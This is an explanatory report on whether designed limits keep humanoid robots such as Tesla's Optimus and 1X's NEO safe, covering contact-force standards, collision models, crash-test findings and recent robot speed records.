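# Whether designed limits on humanoid robots stay safe as hardware and autonomy improve

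## The claim that a limited robot is a safe robot

A humanoid robot has two arms and two legs and is roughly the size of a person. Makers choose that shape so that the robot can use stairs, doors and tools built for people, and many want it to work in the same rooms as people. Older factory robots, which are large arms bolted to the floor, usually work behind a fence. Without a fence, something else has to protect people nearby, and often it is a limit on the robot itself. The robot may be light, slow, weak or soft to the touch, or its software may restrict what it does. The claim is that a robot limited in this way cannot do anyone much harm.

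Elon Musk presented physical limits as a safety feature when he announced Tesla's planned humanoid robot, the Tesla Bot, codenamed Optimus, on 19 August 2021. Tesla had not yet built the robot, and a performer in a robot costume danced on stage instead. The robot would stand 5 ft 8 in (173 cm) tall, weigh about 125 lb (57 kg) and reach about 5 mph (8 km/h). According to New Atlas, it would carry up to 45 lb (20 kg) and deadlift up to 150 lb (68 kg). Southwell (2021), in *Human in Robot Costume Actually Good Metaphor for How Close Tesla Is*, recorded Musk as saying that Tesla was designing the robot, "on a mechanical level and a physical level", so that people could run away from it and "most likely overpower" it. He said of the 5 mph speed that "if you can run faster than that, it'll be fine".

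Even then he hedged, saying "hopefully" about the speed and "most likely" about whether a person could overpower the robot. The weight of 125 lb was also ambitious. Southwell pointed out that it is near the bottom of the healthy range for a human of that height, and a human does not have to carry batteries.

Tesla announced on 21 October 2026 that it had started building its Optimus robot at its factory in Fremont, California. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reproduces the post, while Habertürk's *Tesla Optimus insansı robotu Fremont fabrikasında üretime başladı* puts the actual start at the end of August. Tesla designed the line for a million robots a year but has not published how many it has built, as Tesla Mag's *Optimus* notes. Musk expects to deliver the first ones to outside companies around the end of 2027. The early buyers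 will probably be industrial firms with dangerous or repetitive work, with households following later, according to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026). Musk kept to that schedule at the shareholder meeting of 3 December, as 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026) reported. He has postponed outside sales before, from the end of 2025 to 2026, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk delays Tesla Optimus humanoid robot timeline* (2024).

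The October post praises the manufacturing process but doesn't give the robot's weight, top speed or strength. Musk also told analysts that Tesla was still changing parts of the design, according to cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern*. So the 2021 numbers are what Tesla intended before it had a prototype, and they may not describe the robot it is now manufacturing.

### How a humanoid works

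Actuators drive a humanoid's joints. The 2021 design had 40 of them: 12 in the arms, 12 in the hands, 12 in the legs, and two each in the torso and neck (Mihalascu, 2021, *Tesla Bot Prototype Coming In 2022 To Rid Us Of Boring Work*). An electric actuator typically contains a motor, gears, and sensors that measure the joint's position and sometimes the force on it. Some earlier humanoids used hydraulic actuators, which run on pressurised oil. Southwell contrasts Tesla's plan with Boston Dynamics' Atlas, which had 28 hydraulic actuators.

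An actuator delivers torque, or turning force, which is the force at the end of a lever multiplied by the lever's length. Suppose a robot holds Tesla's 45 lb load in one hand, 60 cm out from the shoulder. The load pulls down with about 200 newtons, so the shoulder has to supply 200 × 0.6 = 120 newton metres, before counting the weight of the arm. A small electric motor cannot supply that directly, because it produces perhaps 1.2 newton metres at 3,000 turns a minute. Gears with a ratio of 100 to 1 reduce the speed and increase the torque, so the joint gets about 120 newton metres at 30 turns a minute, minus losses to friction.

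Gears also make the arm harder to push back. They multiply the motor's resistance to being sped up or slowed down by the square of the gear ratio, so a ratio of 100 multiplies it by 10,000. Engineers call the result reflected inertia. It can make an arm built from light materials behave like a heavy one when it hits someone, so a robot's total weight is a poor guide to how hard its hand would hit.

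A humanoid also needs continuous powered control, called active balance, to stay upright. A crude model treats the robot as a weight on a stick that pivots at the ankle. If the weight is a distance *x* from the point directly above the pivot, gravity accelerates it further out at (*g*/*h*)*x*, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared and *h* is the weight's height, so the error grows exponentially. With *h* at 0.9 m, an error of 1 cm becomes about 14 cm within a second if the ankle motors supply no correcting torque. A real robot measures its lean and corrects it hundreds of times a second by pressing with its feet, swinging its arms or taking a step. Tesla's 2021 design had feet that tilt on two axes for this purpose, along with force sensing.

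Engineers once wrote most of a robot's movements as explicit rules and equations. They still write some that way, but increasingly they use a learned policy, a controller trained from data or simulation that turns sensor readings into movements. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) describes Tesla's training plan, which starts with robots watching factory workers, demonstrations by a dedicated data-collection team, and internet videos of people handling things. Tesla then wants to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks repeatedly in what it calls the Optimus Academy, partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and keeps those that score well. A policy trained this way contains no explicit rule limiting how fast the hand can move. A maker who wants a firm limit on speed or force has to build it into the electronics that drive the motors, or into the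 motors and gears themselves.

A person can also control the robot from a distance, typically with a headset that shows the view from its cameras and controllers that move its hands. Onlookers cannot always tell when this is happening. When an Optimus toppled backwards at a demonstration in Miami in December 2025, its hand movements during the fall started a dispute over whether someone had been operating it remotely, according to the investor article *Tesla Aktie*. Remote operation matters for safety claims because the operator adds human judgement and skill. An operator could use the robot's hands to unlock a gate even if the robot's own software could not.

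### Kinds of limit

For any limit on a robot, we should ask why it is there and what someone would have to change to remove it.

A designed limit is a cap on a robot's mass, speed, force, tasks or places that its maker chose to keep people safe. The 5 mph top speed is a clear example, by Musk's account. A technical limit is something the robot cannot do because engineers have not yet managed it. Optimus cannot yet do a wide range of jobs on its own, and Musk said in October that much work remained before it could. Tesla did not choose this limit as a safeguard and is spending heavily to remove it. Its efforts include the Academy and a new chip, due in the robot around April 2027, which Tesla Mag reports will have about ten times the computing power of the current one.

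The robot's 5 mph running speed can be read as a safety cap or as the best its engineers could do. Morris (2021), in *Elon Musk unveils Tesla robot, baffling analysts and thrilling the Internet*, listed it with the 45 lb and 150 lb figures as something the robot would be *able* to do. That is a fair reading for a company without a prototype, since 5 mph was as much a target to reach as a ceiling to stay under. The difference matters once the engineers work out how to make the robot faster, because it will then speed up unless 5 mph was a safety cap and the company keeps choosing to enforce it. Humanoids have already learned to run, jump and spar in demonstrations, as 易 notes, so this choice is already a practical one.

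A hardware limit is set by a robot's physical parts and changes only if the parts change. If a shoulder's motor and gears give 40 newton metres at full power, someone has to open the robot and fit a different motor or different gears to get 60. A software limit is set by code or settings on a machine that could physically do more, such as a setting that holds a robot to 1 metre a second indoors when its legs are capable of 2. Changing a software limit takes an edit, and if the maker can send updates over the internet, one edit can reach every robot it has sold.

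The hard case is a strong motor that a setting keeps weak. Suppose a maker fits a shoulder that can deliver 120 newton metres, because customers sometimes want heavy boxes moved, and caps it at 40 whenever people are nearby. Torque in an electric motor is nearly proportional to current, so the cap can be as simple as a maximum current stored in the motor's drive electronics. A force gauge pressed against this robot's hand may show the same steady push as it would for a robot with a small motor, and the maker may describe both as robots with weak arms. The cap is still a software limit, even if it is on a separate chip behind a password, because the parts can produce three times the torque and only a stored number prevents it.

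Musk's phrase "on a mechanical level" suggests a hardware limit, but that is a little hard to reconcile with the lifting figure. If the robot can lift 150 lb off the floor, either it is that strong around people too, or something other than its mechanics makes it weaker. Tesla did not specify in its 2021 announcement which it meant.

### The order of safeguards

Engineers who work on machine safety rank the ways of dealing with a hazard. The best is to remove it by design, for example by rounding off a sharp edge or using a motor too small to crush a finger. Where that is impossible or would ruin the machine, they guard against the hazard with something like a fence or a sensor that stops the machine when someone comes close. Warnings come last and cover only the danger that remains after the other two. Engineers use this order because a hazard that has been removed needs nothing further,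 while a guard has to work when someone needs it, and a warning works only if a person reads, remembers and follows it.

A hardware limit on strength or weight belongs at the top of this order. A software limit on a strong robot is closer to a guard, because the robot is still strong and the control system has to restrain it every time. An instruction to keep children two metres away is a warning. Technical limits don't belong in the ranking, because nobody put them there to protect people and nobody is responsible for maintaining them.

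For humanoids, the measure at the top of the order is also the expensive one, because the strength that could hurt someone is largely the strength customers are paying for. A robot too weak to injure anybody may be too weak to carry the 45 lb. Makers therefore have a reason to build the stronger machine and limit it with software.

### What the claim assumes

"The robot is limited, so it is safe" is too short to test as it stands. Spelled out, it rests on six premises.

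1. **Contact stays below injury.** When the robot strikes, squeezes or falls against someone, the force and pressure stay under the level that would injure that person, on whatever part of the body it touches.
2. **A person can get away or resist.** Getting away means outrunning the robot: keeping or increasing one's distance from it while it moves towards one. Resisting means overpowering it: holding back a limb, breaking its grip, pushing it over or disabling it by bodily strength. This is the premise that Musk voiced in 2021.
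3. **The robot can be stopped without harm.** Someone, or some automatic system, can halt it in time, and halting it does not hurt anyone. For a machine that stands by active balance, this includes what its body does once the motors stop holding it up.
4. **The limit stays in place during use.** The cap that the maker tested is still there after a software update, a repair, a year of wear, an electrical fault, or an owner's attempt to get more out of the machine.
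5. **What the robot cannot yet do will not change without notice.** Where people are safe only because of a technical limit, they find out that the robot is about to gain the missing ability before it gains it.
6. **A robot within its limits cannot do serious harm in other ways.** Slow, gentle movement is enough to open a valve, carry a pan of hot oil or lock a door. The premise is that actions like these do not lead to the serious injuries that the limits on speed and force were supposed to rule out.

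Not every robot's safety depends equally on all six. If no possible contact with a robot could injure anyone, nobody would need to escape or resist it. If some contacts could injure, safety would also depend on escape, resistance and stopping. For a robot that moves only under a remote operator's control, safety depends hardly at all on gaps in its software's abilities and a great deal on what the operator does with the robot's hands.

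## Limits on the force of contact

Engineers can partly predict whether contact with a robot would injure someone. They can estimate the peak force of a collision from the mass and speed of the moving part and the stiffness of the body part it hits, then compare that force with what people have tolerated in experiments. The calculation is simple, and most of the disagreement is about which numbers to use in it.

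### Two masses and a spring

The usual model treats the robot as a single mass m_R and the struck part of the person as a single mass m_H, with a spring of stiffness *k* between them representing the compressed flesh. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), a critical review of contact limits, gives the full derivation.

The robot's effective mass, m_R, is the inertia that the moving part presents at the point of contact in the direction of the blow, which can differ from the mass measured on a scale. It changes with posture, and an arm can have a much higher effective mass when it pokes end-on than when it swings sideways. The person's mass is also an effective mass. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but engineers count it as 2 kg because part of the upper arm moves with it. They count a thigh as 75 kg, the weight of the whole body, because someone standing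 on a leg can't pull it out of the way.

Let the robot arrive at speed *v* while the person stands still. (If both are moving, *v* is the speed at which they close.) The spring compresses until both lumps travel at the same speed, v*. The collision conserves momentum, so

m_R v = (m_R + m_H) v*, which gives v* = m_R v / (m_R + m_H).

Before contact the moving energy is ½ m_R v². At the moment of greatest compression it is ½ (m_R + m_H) v*². The difference has gone into the spring, and after substituting for v* it comes to

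E = ½ μ v², where μ = 1/(1/m_R + 1/m_H).

Physicists call μ the reduced mass. It combines the two masses and is always smaller than the smaller one. A spring pressed with force *F* stores F²/2k, so setting F²/2k equal to ½ μ v² gives the peak force:

F = v √(μk).

The highest speed that keeps the force under a limit F_max is therefore

v_max = F_max / √(μk).

Doubling the speed doubles the peak force, while doubling the robot's mass raises it by less. Once the robot is much heavier than the part it hits, μ is nearly equal to m_H and further mass adds almost nothing to the peak. Zanella and colleagues point out that a heavy robot still has most of its energy when the force peaks, and that energy can push the person after the blow. Whether the two bodies then bounce apart or stick together does not affect the peak force, which has already passed.

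### Force and pressure limits by body region

To set F_max, engineers mostly turn to ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016 for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. According to Zanella and colleagues, ISO carried the contact limits over unchanged into the 2025 edition of its main standard for industrial robot systems. ISO excludes non-industrial robots from the specification's scope but notes that the principles can be useful elsewhere. The limits can serve as a reference for household humanoids, but nobody has formally adopted them for that use.

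ISO distinguishes two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot traps a body part against something else, such as a table or another part of the machine. In transient contact, the body part can recoil. Tissue tolerates a brief blow better than a long squeeze, so for most of the body the transient limits are twice the quasi-static ones. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guidance sheet from the German statutory accident insurers, reproduces the limits and gives spring constants for testing against them. The brief-blow column below applies the transient multipliers.

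| Body region | Squeeze: force (N) | Brief blow: force (N) | Squeeze: pressure (N/cm²) | Stiffness (N/mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 130 | 110–130 | 150 |
| Face | 65 | 65 | 110 | 75 |
| Neck | 150 | 300 | 140–210 | 50 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 | 120–170 | 25 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 | 140 | 10 |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 | 320 | 180–190 | 40 |
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 280 | 190–300 | 75 |
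| Thigh and knee | 220 | 440 | 220–250 | 50 |
| Lower leg | 130 | 260 | 210–220 | 60 |

The skull and face get no extra allowance for brief contact. DGUV wants designers to rule out contact with the head through the layout of the workplace, and never to allow contact with the eyes or larynx. An installer can do this for an arm bolted to a bench by keeping it below shoulder height. Layout can't rule out head contact for a humanoid as tall as a person, because its hands move at the height of a seated adult's or standing child's face whenever it reaches across a table.

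A robot has to meet the force limit and the pressure limit at once. Pressure matters most for edges and corners, and force for broad or padded surfaces, because a soft pad can spare the skin while the load still reaches deeper tissue. According to DGUV (2019), the permitted force at first rises in proportion to the contact area. On the breastbone, where the pressure limit is 120 N/cm², the contact area must reach about 1.2 cm² before the full 140 N is acceptable. A corner touching 0.2 cm² of skin there may press with only 24 N.

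### A blow to the chest

A robot may bump into someone's chest and leave them free to recoil. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists the specification's effective mass for the chest as 40 kg. The stiffness is 25 N/mm (25,000 N/m), and the force limit for a brief blow is 280 N.

With an effective robot mass of 5 kg, μ is 4.4 kg and √(μk) is 333, so the highest acceptable speed is 280/333 = 0.84 m/s. With 15 kg, μ is 10.9 kg and the highest acceptable speed falls to 0.54 m/s. Tripling the robot's effective mass therefore lowers the limit by about a third. In both cases, the chest absorbs about 1.6 joules at the limit.

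The specification's rule of thumb for a robot's effective mass is half its total moving mass plus its payload. The 15 kg case therefore corresponds to a 30 kg robot with every part moving and nothing in its hands. If that robot carries a 10 kg box, the speed limit drops to 0.45 m/s. At an ordinary walking pace of about 1.4 m/s, the empty-handed robot would hit a person's chest with about 730 N, more than two and a half times the force limit. ISO wrote the effective-mass rule for arms on a fixed base, so it is only a rough guide for a walking robot.

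The speed limits are much lower for contact with the face, which has an effective mass of 4.4 kg. The same two robots would have to stay below 0.16 and 0.13 m/s.

### The pain experiments

The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz project that the German insurers commissioned. Researchers tested 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body with an algometer, which presses a probe against the skin with slowly rising force, and recorded the pressure at which the sensation turned into pain. According to DGUV's notes, the limit for each place is the third quartile of those readings, so about three quarters of the subjects had begun to feel pain at or below it. Contact at the limit should still be well short of causing an injury.

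The force limits have a different and weaker basis. DGUV's research institute drew them from 180 existing publications, aiming to keep injuries below level 1 (minor) on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS). The doubling for brief contact also rests on older literature. DGUV considers these values conservative but says more research is under way, and ISO expects them to change in later editions.

The Mainz tests applied slow pressure to people who were holding still, which is not much like a collision with a robot. To fill this gap, the German applied-research institute Fraunhofer IFF (2021) ran further studies between 2015 and 2019. It subjected more than 100 people to pendulum impacts and pinching by an algometer, and calculated separate limits for brief and sustained contact at all 29 places.

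Healthy adults are a reasonable sample for a factory, but a home may contain a toddler or a grandmother with brittle bones. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) argue that acceptable limits depend on the user, and that contact near a premature baby's head or airway, for example, would need evidence specific to that baby's vulnerability. None of the limits in the table is backed by that kind of evidence.

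### Too strict or too loose

Engineers who need robots to be productive tend to find the limits too strict. In *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023) call the speed limit derived from them "severely conservative", mainly because its formula uses half the robot's moving mass, which is often a large overestimate of the mass a person feels on contact. They propose controlling the energy the robot can transfer instead of capping its speed with such a crude formula.

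Zanella and colleagues agree about the rule of thumb in most cases, but they find that in some postures the true effective mass is higher than the rule gives. The robot may then move faster than is safe.

Their most serious objection concerns trapped body parts. For quasi-static contact, the specification lowers the permitted force but keeps the same collision model, which assumes that the struck part has a finite mass and can move away. A forearm pinned to a table can't, so the correct model sets m_H to infinity, which makes μ equal to the robot's whole effective mass. For a forearm (2 kg, 40 N/mm, 160 N) and a 15 kg robot, the specification's method permits 0.60 m/s, while the corrected method permits only 0.21 m/s. At 0.60 m/s the pinned forearm would take about 470 N, nearly three times the limit. In their own comparison, the gap between the methods is also widest for the neck, hands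 and arms, which are light and would normally move away on impact.

They are less convincing on contact area. They suggest that a maker who knows that the robot's surface touches 2 cm² instead of 1 cm² can double the permitted force, and so double the speed. That works for the pressure limit. But according to DGUV, the force limit comes from separate literature and is meant to protect deeper tissue when the contact is broad and soft. Adding padding to a robot shouldn't exempt it from that limit.

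The review also calculated safe speeds for a Franka Emika Panda, a small research and factory arm. The average safe speed for a blow to the face was 0.22 m/s. Using the rule-of-thumb mass reduced it to 0.15 m/s, and allowing for a trapped head reduced it to 0.10 m/s. If the robot could reliably detect that it would touch only an arm or torso, and that the person was free to recoil, it could move more than ten times faster than in that worst case. This gives makers a strong reason to add cameras and software that estimate which body part is in the way. Safe contact would then depend on the robot recognising a face every time.

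### What the crash tests found

Carmakers have studied head impacts for decades, and robot researchers borrowed their main score, the Head Injury Criterion (HIC). A crash-test dummy records the acceleration of its head, a(t), in multiples of gravity (g). Then

HIC = max over t₁, t₂ of (t₂ − t₁) × [ 1/(t₂ − t₁) × ∫ a(t) dt ]^2.5,

with the integral running from t₁ to t₂. In words, choose any stretch of the impact, average the acceleration over it, raise the average to the power 2.5 and multiply by the length of the stretch in seconds. HIC is the largest value that any stretch gives, up to a maximum length, commonly 36 milliseconds. A steady 50 g for 10 milliseconds scores 177, and 60 g for the same time scores 279.

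In *Requirements for Safe Robots* (2009), Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger of the German Aerospace Center (DLR) describe testing robots at a car-testing centre. They drove DLR's lightweight arm into a standard dummy at up to 2 m/s. The arm weighed 14 kg and had an effective mass of about 4 kg in the test. Every injury score for the head, neck and chest fell in the lowest quarter of the best band in the European car-safety rating. They then let the arm hit a volunteer, at up to 2.7 m/s on the chest, abdomen and shoulder and up to 1.5 m/s on the head, and saw no injury.

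The next tests used industrial robots weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kg against a simplified dummy head. Speed affected the Head Injury Criterion (HIC) far more than weight did. HIC levelled off as the robots got heavier, as the two-mass model predicts. For a head, an effective mass of 17 kg produces about 90% of the highest contact force possible at a given speed. The 2,350 kg robot produced an HIC of 135 at 2.9 m/s and 246 at 3.7 m/s. The chances of a serious injury, level 3 or above on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), were 1.2% and 3.6% respectively.

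HIC can stay low even when a cheekbone breaks, because car engineers designed it to separate life-threatening head injuries from survivable ones. Haddadin and colleagues recorded forces in the kilonewton range, and their simulations suggest that a heavy robot could fracture most facial bones at 0.5 to 1 m/s, though the forehead withstands about 2 m/s. Even a light robot moving at 2 m/s is a major threat to weaker bones such as the upper jaw. The researchers assumed the stiffest bones in the literature, which they estimate makes their figures conservative by a factor of about two. They concluded that HIC is the wrong measure for robots working with people.

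They also thought the official limits of the time were more than ten times too strict. ISO's 2006 standard let a robot work beside people if it stayed below 0.25 m/s, 80 watts or 150 newtons. Their own fracture results show a much smaller margin at the face, where the threshold for a heavy robot was only two to four times the ISO speed limit before allowing for their caution.

The force of a hard blow to the dummy's head rose and fell within 6 to 10 milliseconds. Even when the robot detected contact almost instantly and changed its behaviour within a millisecond, the injury scores didn't improve, because the motors couldn't remove the arm's energy fast enough. Collision detection can stop a robot from continuing to push, but makers can't rely on it to soften a hard, fast impact. Only the robot's speed and effective mass before contact, and any padding, affect that blow.

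### Trapped heads and sharp tools

Those mild scores depend on the head being free to move and the robot being blunt. When something holds the head in place, the levelling-off disappears because μ then equals the robot's effective mass. In the linear model, the peak force on a trapped head is more than 12 times as high for the 2,350 kg robot (effective mass 1,870 kg) as for the 54 kg robot (effective mass 12 kg). Haddadin and colleagues found the same strong dependence on mass when they simulated a trapped upper jaw at 2 m/s. They also cite a United Auto Workers report in which most robot injuries involved a clamped body part.

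Even a light, slow-moving robot can push dangerously hard. When an arm is almost straight, a modest torque at the elbow produces a very large push along the arm, just as a person can lean on a locked arm with little effort. Suppose an arm has two 30 cm segments and an elbow motor that delivers 40 newton metres. With the elbow bent at a right angle, the hand pushes away from the shoulder with about 190 N. With the elbow only 2 cm off the line between shoulder and hand, the same motor produces 2,000 N, if the rest of the arm can bear it. A free-standing humanoid would usually slide or tip backwards before pushing that hard, but one with its back against a kitchen counter might not.

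Low force gives much less protection when the object is sharp. Ten newtons, the weight of a litre of water, is far below every force limit in the table. Applied through a tip of one square millimetre, it produces a pressure of 1,000 N/cm², several times the highest pressure limit. At a safety conference in 2016, Roberta Nelson Shea, of the robot maker Universal Robots, asked whether a "wimpy" robot would still be acceptable if its job was to handle a knife, according to Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*. Pagliarani and colleagues say that clamping and sharp contact need their own criteria, in addition to limits for blunt blows. A household robot that empties the dishwasher will regularly hold knives, and a contact test with an empty hand doesn't cover that.

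### Making an arm lighter to the touch

Designers can lower the effective mass, soften the contact, or both. Lowering the gear ratio is the obvious place to start, since reflected inertia grows with the square of that ratio. If the spinning part of a motor has an inertia of 0.0001 kg m², 100:1 gears raise it to 1 kg m² at the joint. That adds an effective 2.8 kg at a hand 60 cm away (1 divided by 0.6²). With 10:1 gears the same motor adds only 0.03 kg, but the joint loses nine tenths of its strength. Restoring that strength takes a motor with ten times the torque, and if its spinning part also has ten times the inertia, it adds 0.28 kg at the hand. In practice, cutting the gear ratio by ten at constant strength therefore cuts the reflected mass by about ten rather than a hundred.

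Low gearing requires a bigger and heavier motor, so it works only with motors that produce a lot of torque for their weight. 1X, a company that makes household humanoids, says it builds its own motors for this reason. It says off-the-shelf motors are too weak for their weight, so robot makers use high gear ratios, which add friction and reflected inertia. 1X combines stronger motors with low gearing and drives the joints through cables, which it calls tendons. Cables can also let a designer put the motors nearer the trunk, which makes the arm lighter.

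Reducing the arm's weight matters more than it may seem. Haddadin and colleagues showed that in a hard, fast impact, the slight springiness of a lightweight arm's joints already separates the motor from the blow. The hand has almost left the head by the time the joint has wound up enough to pull on the motor, so the mass behind the blow is that of the hand and arm. Low reflected inertia helps more with slower contact and softer body parts, and when someone wants to push the arm away.

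For the same reason, adding softer springs to the joints made almost no difference to a head impact in their simulations. A spring can also store energy and release it suddenly, so a springy joint can throw the hand faster than the motor alone could move it. Haddadin and colleagues concluded that at full speed a springy joint may be more dangerous than a stiff one.

Padding reduces the peak force of a collision until it is fully compressed, after which the person feels the hard part underneath. In the chest example, a 5 kg robot moving at 1 m/s produces a peak force of 333 N against the bare chest. A soft cover with a stiffness of 5 N/mm lowers that to about 136 N, but the cover has to compress by 27 mm, and the compression grows in proportion to the speed.

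### NEO: 30 kg and 8 metres per second

1X's NEO uses nearly all of these methods. Oitzman (2025) reported in *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder* that it is 5 ft 6 in (168 cm) tall and weighs 66 lb (29.9 kg), with tendon-driven joints and a soft polymer lattice covering its body from head to toe. heise online's *1X shows humanoid robot Neo for domestic use* compared that weight with 57 kg for Tesla's Optimus Gen 2 and 70 kg for Figure 02, a humanoid from the US company Figure. 1X also claims on its specification list that the joints have no pinch points and that HIC is below 250. It lists the joints' "backdrivability" as 95%, presumably a measure of how easily someone can turn the motor by pushing on the limb.

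Under "Speed", the same list gives the hands 8.0 m/s.

The list doesn't give the hand's effective mass, so this calculation assumes 1 kg. At 0.25 m/s, the speed in ISO's 2006 standard, the hand has ½ × 1 × 0.25² = 0.03 joules of kinetic energy. At 8 m/s it has ½ × 1 × 8² = 32 joules, about a thousand times as much. In the model, the peak force on an unpadded chest at 8 m/s is 1,250 N, and the limit is 280 N. The soft cover from the earlier example would reduce the force to around 500 N, but only if it were more than 10 cm thick. On the face, the peak force is nearly 2,000 N and the limit is 65 N, so the hand would have to slow to 0.26 m/s to comply. The draft of ISO's *Safety of machinery*, which covers contact with moving machine parts generally, sets a limit of 0.18 joules per square centimetre for the mildest class of impact. To meet that limit, the 32 joules would have to be spread over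 almost 180 cm², an area larger than a palm.

These force estimates are rough, because flesh and bone don't behave as simple springs at such loads. Still, the energy is close to that of blows known to break bone. Haddadin and colleagues cite cadaver tests in which the forehead bone, one of the strongest in the head, fractured at as little as 37 joules.

The claimed HIC of below 250 does little to change this. The repair website iFixit reproduces the full specification list, which gives neither the impact speed nor which part of the robot made contact. Even if the claim is accurate, 250 is not a demanding limit for a household machine, since the 2,350 kg industrial robot would have met it at 3.7 m/s. An HIC below 250 also does not rule out the blow just described. For a 1 kg hand hitting a head at 8 m/s, the two-mass model gives an HIC of roughly 60 with the specification's stiffness for the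 face, and about 180 with a head stiff enough to match the DLR simulations. NEO could therefore meet its HIC claim at full hand speed and still break someone's cheekbone. With a 2 kg hand, the range would be about 150 to 440, so nobody can check the claim properly until 1X publishes its measurement method.

NEO has no pinch points, so its joints shouldn't catch a child's finger, but the robot could still trap someone between its hand and a wall.

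1X may well keep the hands far below 8 m/s when NEO is near people, and most household tasks don't need anything like that speed. The published figures may also be out of date, since 1X redesigned the hands in 2026, before the first household deliveries, according to Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"*. But a cap below 8 m/s would be a software limit. Under DGUV's rules for industrial robots, a tester may count a speed limit only if the maker has built it as a safety function. Otherwise the tester has to assume the highest speed the machine can reach. DGUV also warns that the term "lightweight robot" alone doesn't imply any safety properties.

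### What a better motor buys

Low gearing makes an arm easy to push, but it also lets the arm move fast. The small motor and 100:1 gears from the earlier section turn the joint 30 times a minute, so a hand 60 cm from the joint moves at 1.9 m/s. With 10:1 gears, the hand could in principle reach 19 m/s. The old, heavily geared arm was clumsy and hard to push away, but its gears were also a hardware limit on its speed. If its hand had an effective mass of 4 kg, its hardest blow would carry about 7 joules, less than a quarter of the energy of a 1 kg hand moving at 8 m/s.

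Limiting a robot's strength also doesn't give much protection against a blow if the arm has room to speed up. A steady force of 64 N, roughly what it takes to hold up a 6.5 kg bag, gives the robot's hand 32 joules of kinetic energy over half a metre.

A maker can use better motors to make contact gentler, by keeping the robot's strength and speed the same while using lower gearing and a lighter arm. It can also keep the gearing and sell a stronger robot, or use the lighter arm to move faster. Since the force of a blow is v√(μk), a designer who doubles the hand's speed has to cut the combined mass to a quarter to keep the force the same. Going from 0.25 to 8 m/s would require cutting the mass about a thousandfold, which no improvement in motors will make possible.

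1X describes its motors and cable drives as making robots that are both safe and dynamic, able to lift loads like those a person can. A maker that wanted only a gentle robot could limit its speed in hardware. A motor's top speed depends on its windings and supply voltage, so the maker could choose parts that can't drive the hand past 1 m/s, and no update over the internet would change that. The robot would then be slow at everything, including catching a falling glass or saving itself from a stumble. 1X evidently didn't make that choice for NEO, which has a published hand speed of 8 m/s.

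## Whether a person can outrun or overpower a humanoid

Musk said in 2021 that people could outrun Tesla's robot and probably overpower it, but one part of this claim could be false while the other is true. A robot may be too fast to escape but light enough to push over, or slow but with a grip that a child can't open. Being able to escape or overpower a robot matters even if it isn't hostile. It might grab someone's sleeve along with the laundry, or its remote operator might walk it into a person they haven't seen.

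### Speeds from 2021 to 2026

In March 2024 the Chinese company Unitree set a humanoid speed record when its H1 reached 3.3 m/s, according to Live Science's *Chinese scientists build world's fastest humanoid robot*. The following year Beijing held its first half marathon for humanoids. Smithsonian Magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) reports that only 6 of the 21 entrants finished. The winner took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, averaging 2.2 m/s, or about 5 mph, the speed Musk had said people could outrun.

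In April 2026 a robot called Lightning, from the phone maker Honor, won the same half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. It steered itself and beat the human world record of 57:20, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). Sprint times also fell steeply. The best 100 m time at the 2025 World Humanoid Robot Games was 21.50 seconds, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot breaks human 100m record with 9.39 dash* (2026). A robot called Tiangong Ultra won the 2026 final in 8.64 seconds, nearly a second faster than Usain Bolt's record, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026). *How AI is transforming human robots* (Powrie, 2026) attributes the half-marathon gains to stronger hip and knee actuators, lighter legs, liquid cooling and better control software.

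These robots were built or modified for speed. Tiangong Ultra's developers built it specifically for track events and lightened it for the 2026 season, according to Global Times' *Chinese humanoid robot Tiangong breaks 100m record again with 8.86-second sprint*. Honor lengthened Lightning's legs by 10 cm between April and August, according to 444's *Usain Bolt világcsúcsánál is gyorsabban futotta le a 100 métert* (2026). Unitree removed an H1's head to save weight before the robot reached 10 m/s, according to NDTV's *China's Humanoid Robot Hits 10 Metres/Second Sprint* (2026).

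Robots that people can buy or order are mostly slower. In *Booster Lab*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a small humanoid, the Booster T1, at up to 2.0 m/s. EngineAI's PM01, which is just under 4 ft tall, walks at about the same speed, according to Fox News.

NEO, a household robot, is the exception. When 1X showed a test version in August 2024, heise online gave its top running speed as 12 km/h (3.3 m/s). 1X's *NEO* page now lists 6.2 m/s, so the claimed speed has nearly doubled while the weight has stayed at about 30 kg. Both speeds come from 1X, and this report has no independent measurement of either. If the newer figure is right, NEO can briefly run slightly faster than the average pace of the human half-marathon record, which is 6.1 m/s.

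| Robot | Date | Kind of machine | Speed (m/s) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Bot | 2021 | Planned product | 2.2 | Maker's target |
| Unitree H1 | March 2024 | General-purpose robot | 3.3 | Maker's video |
| NEO test version | August 2024 | Household prototype | 3.3 | Maker's claim |
| Half-marathon winner | 2025 | Racing entry | 2.2 | Average over 21.1 km |
| NEO | Current list | Household product | 6.2 | Maker's claim |
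| Lightning | April 2026 | Racing machine | 7.0 | Average over 21.1 km |
| Booster T1 | June 2026 | Small research robot | 2.0 | Developers' trial |
| Lightning | August 2026 | Racing machine | 14.5 | Peak in a test |
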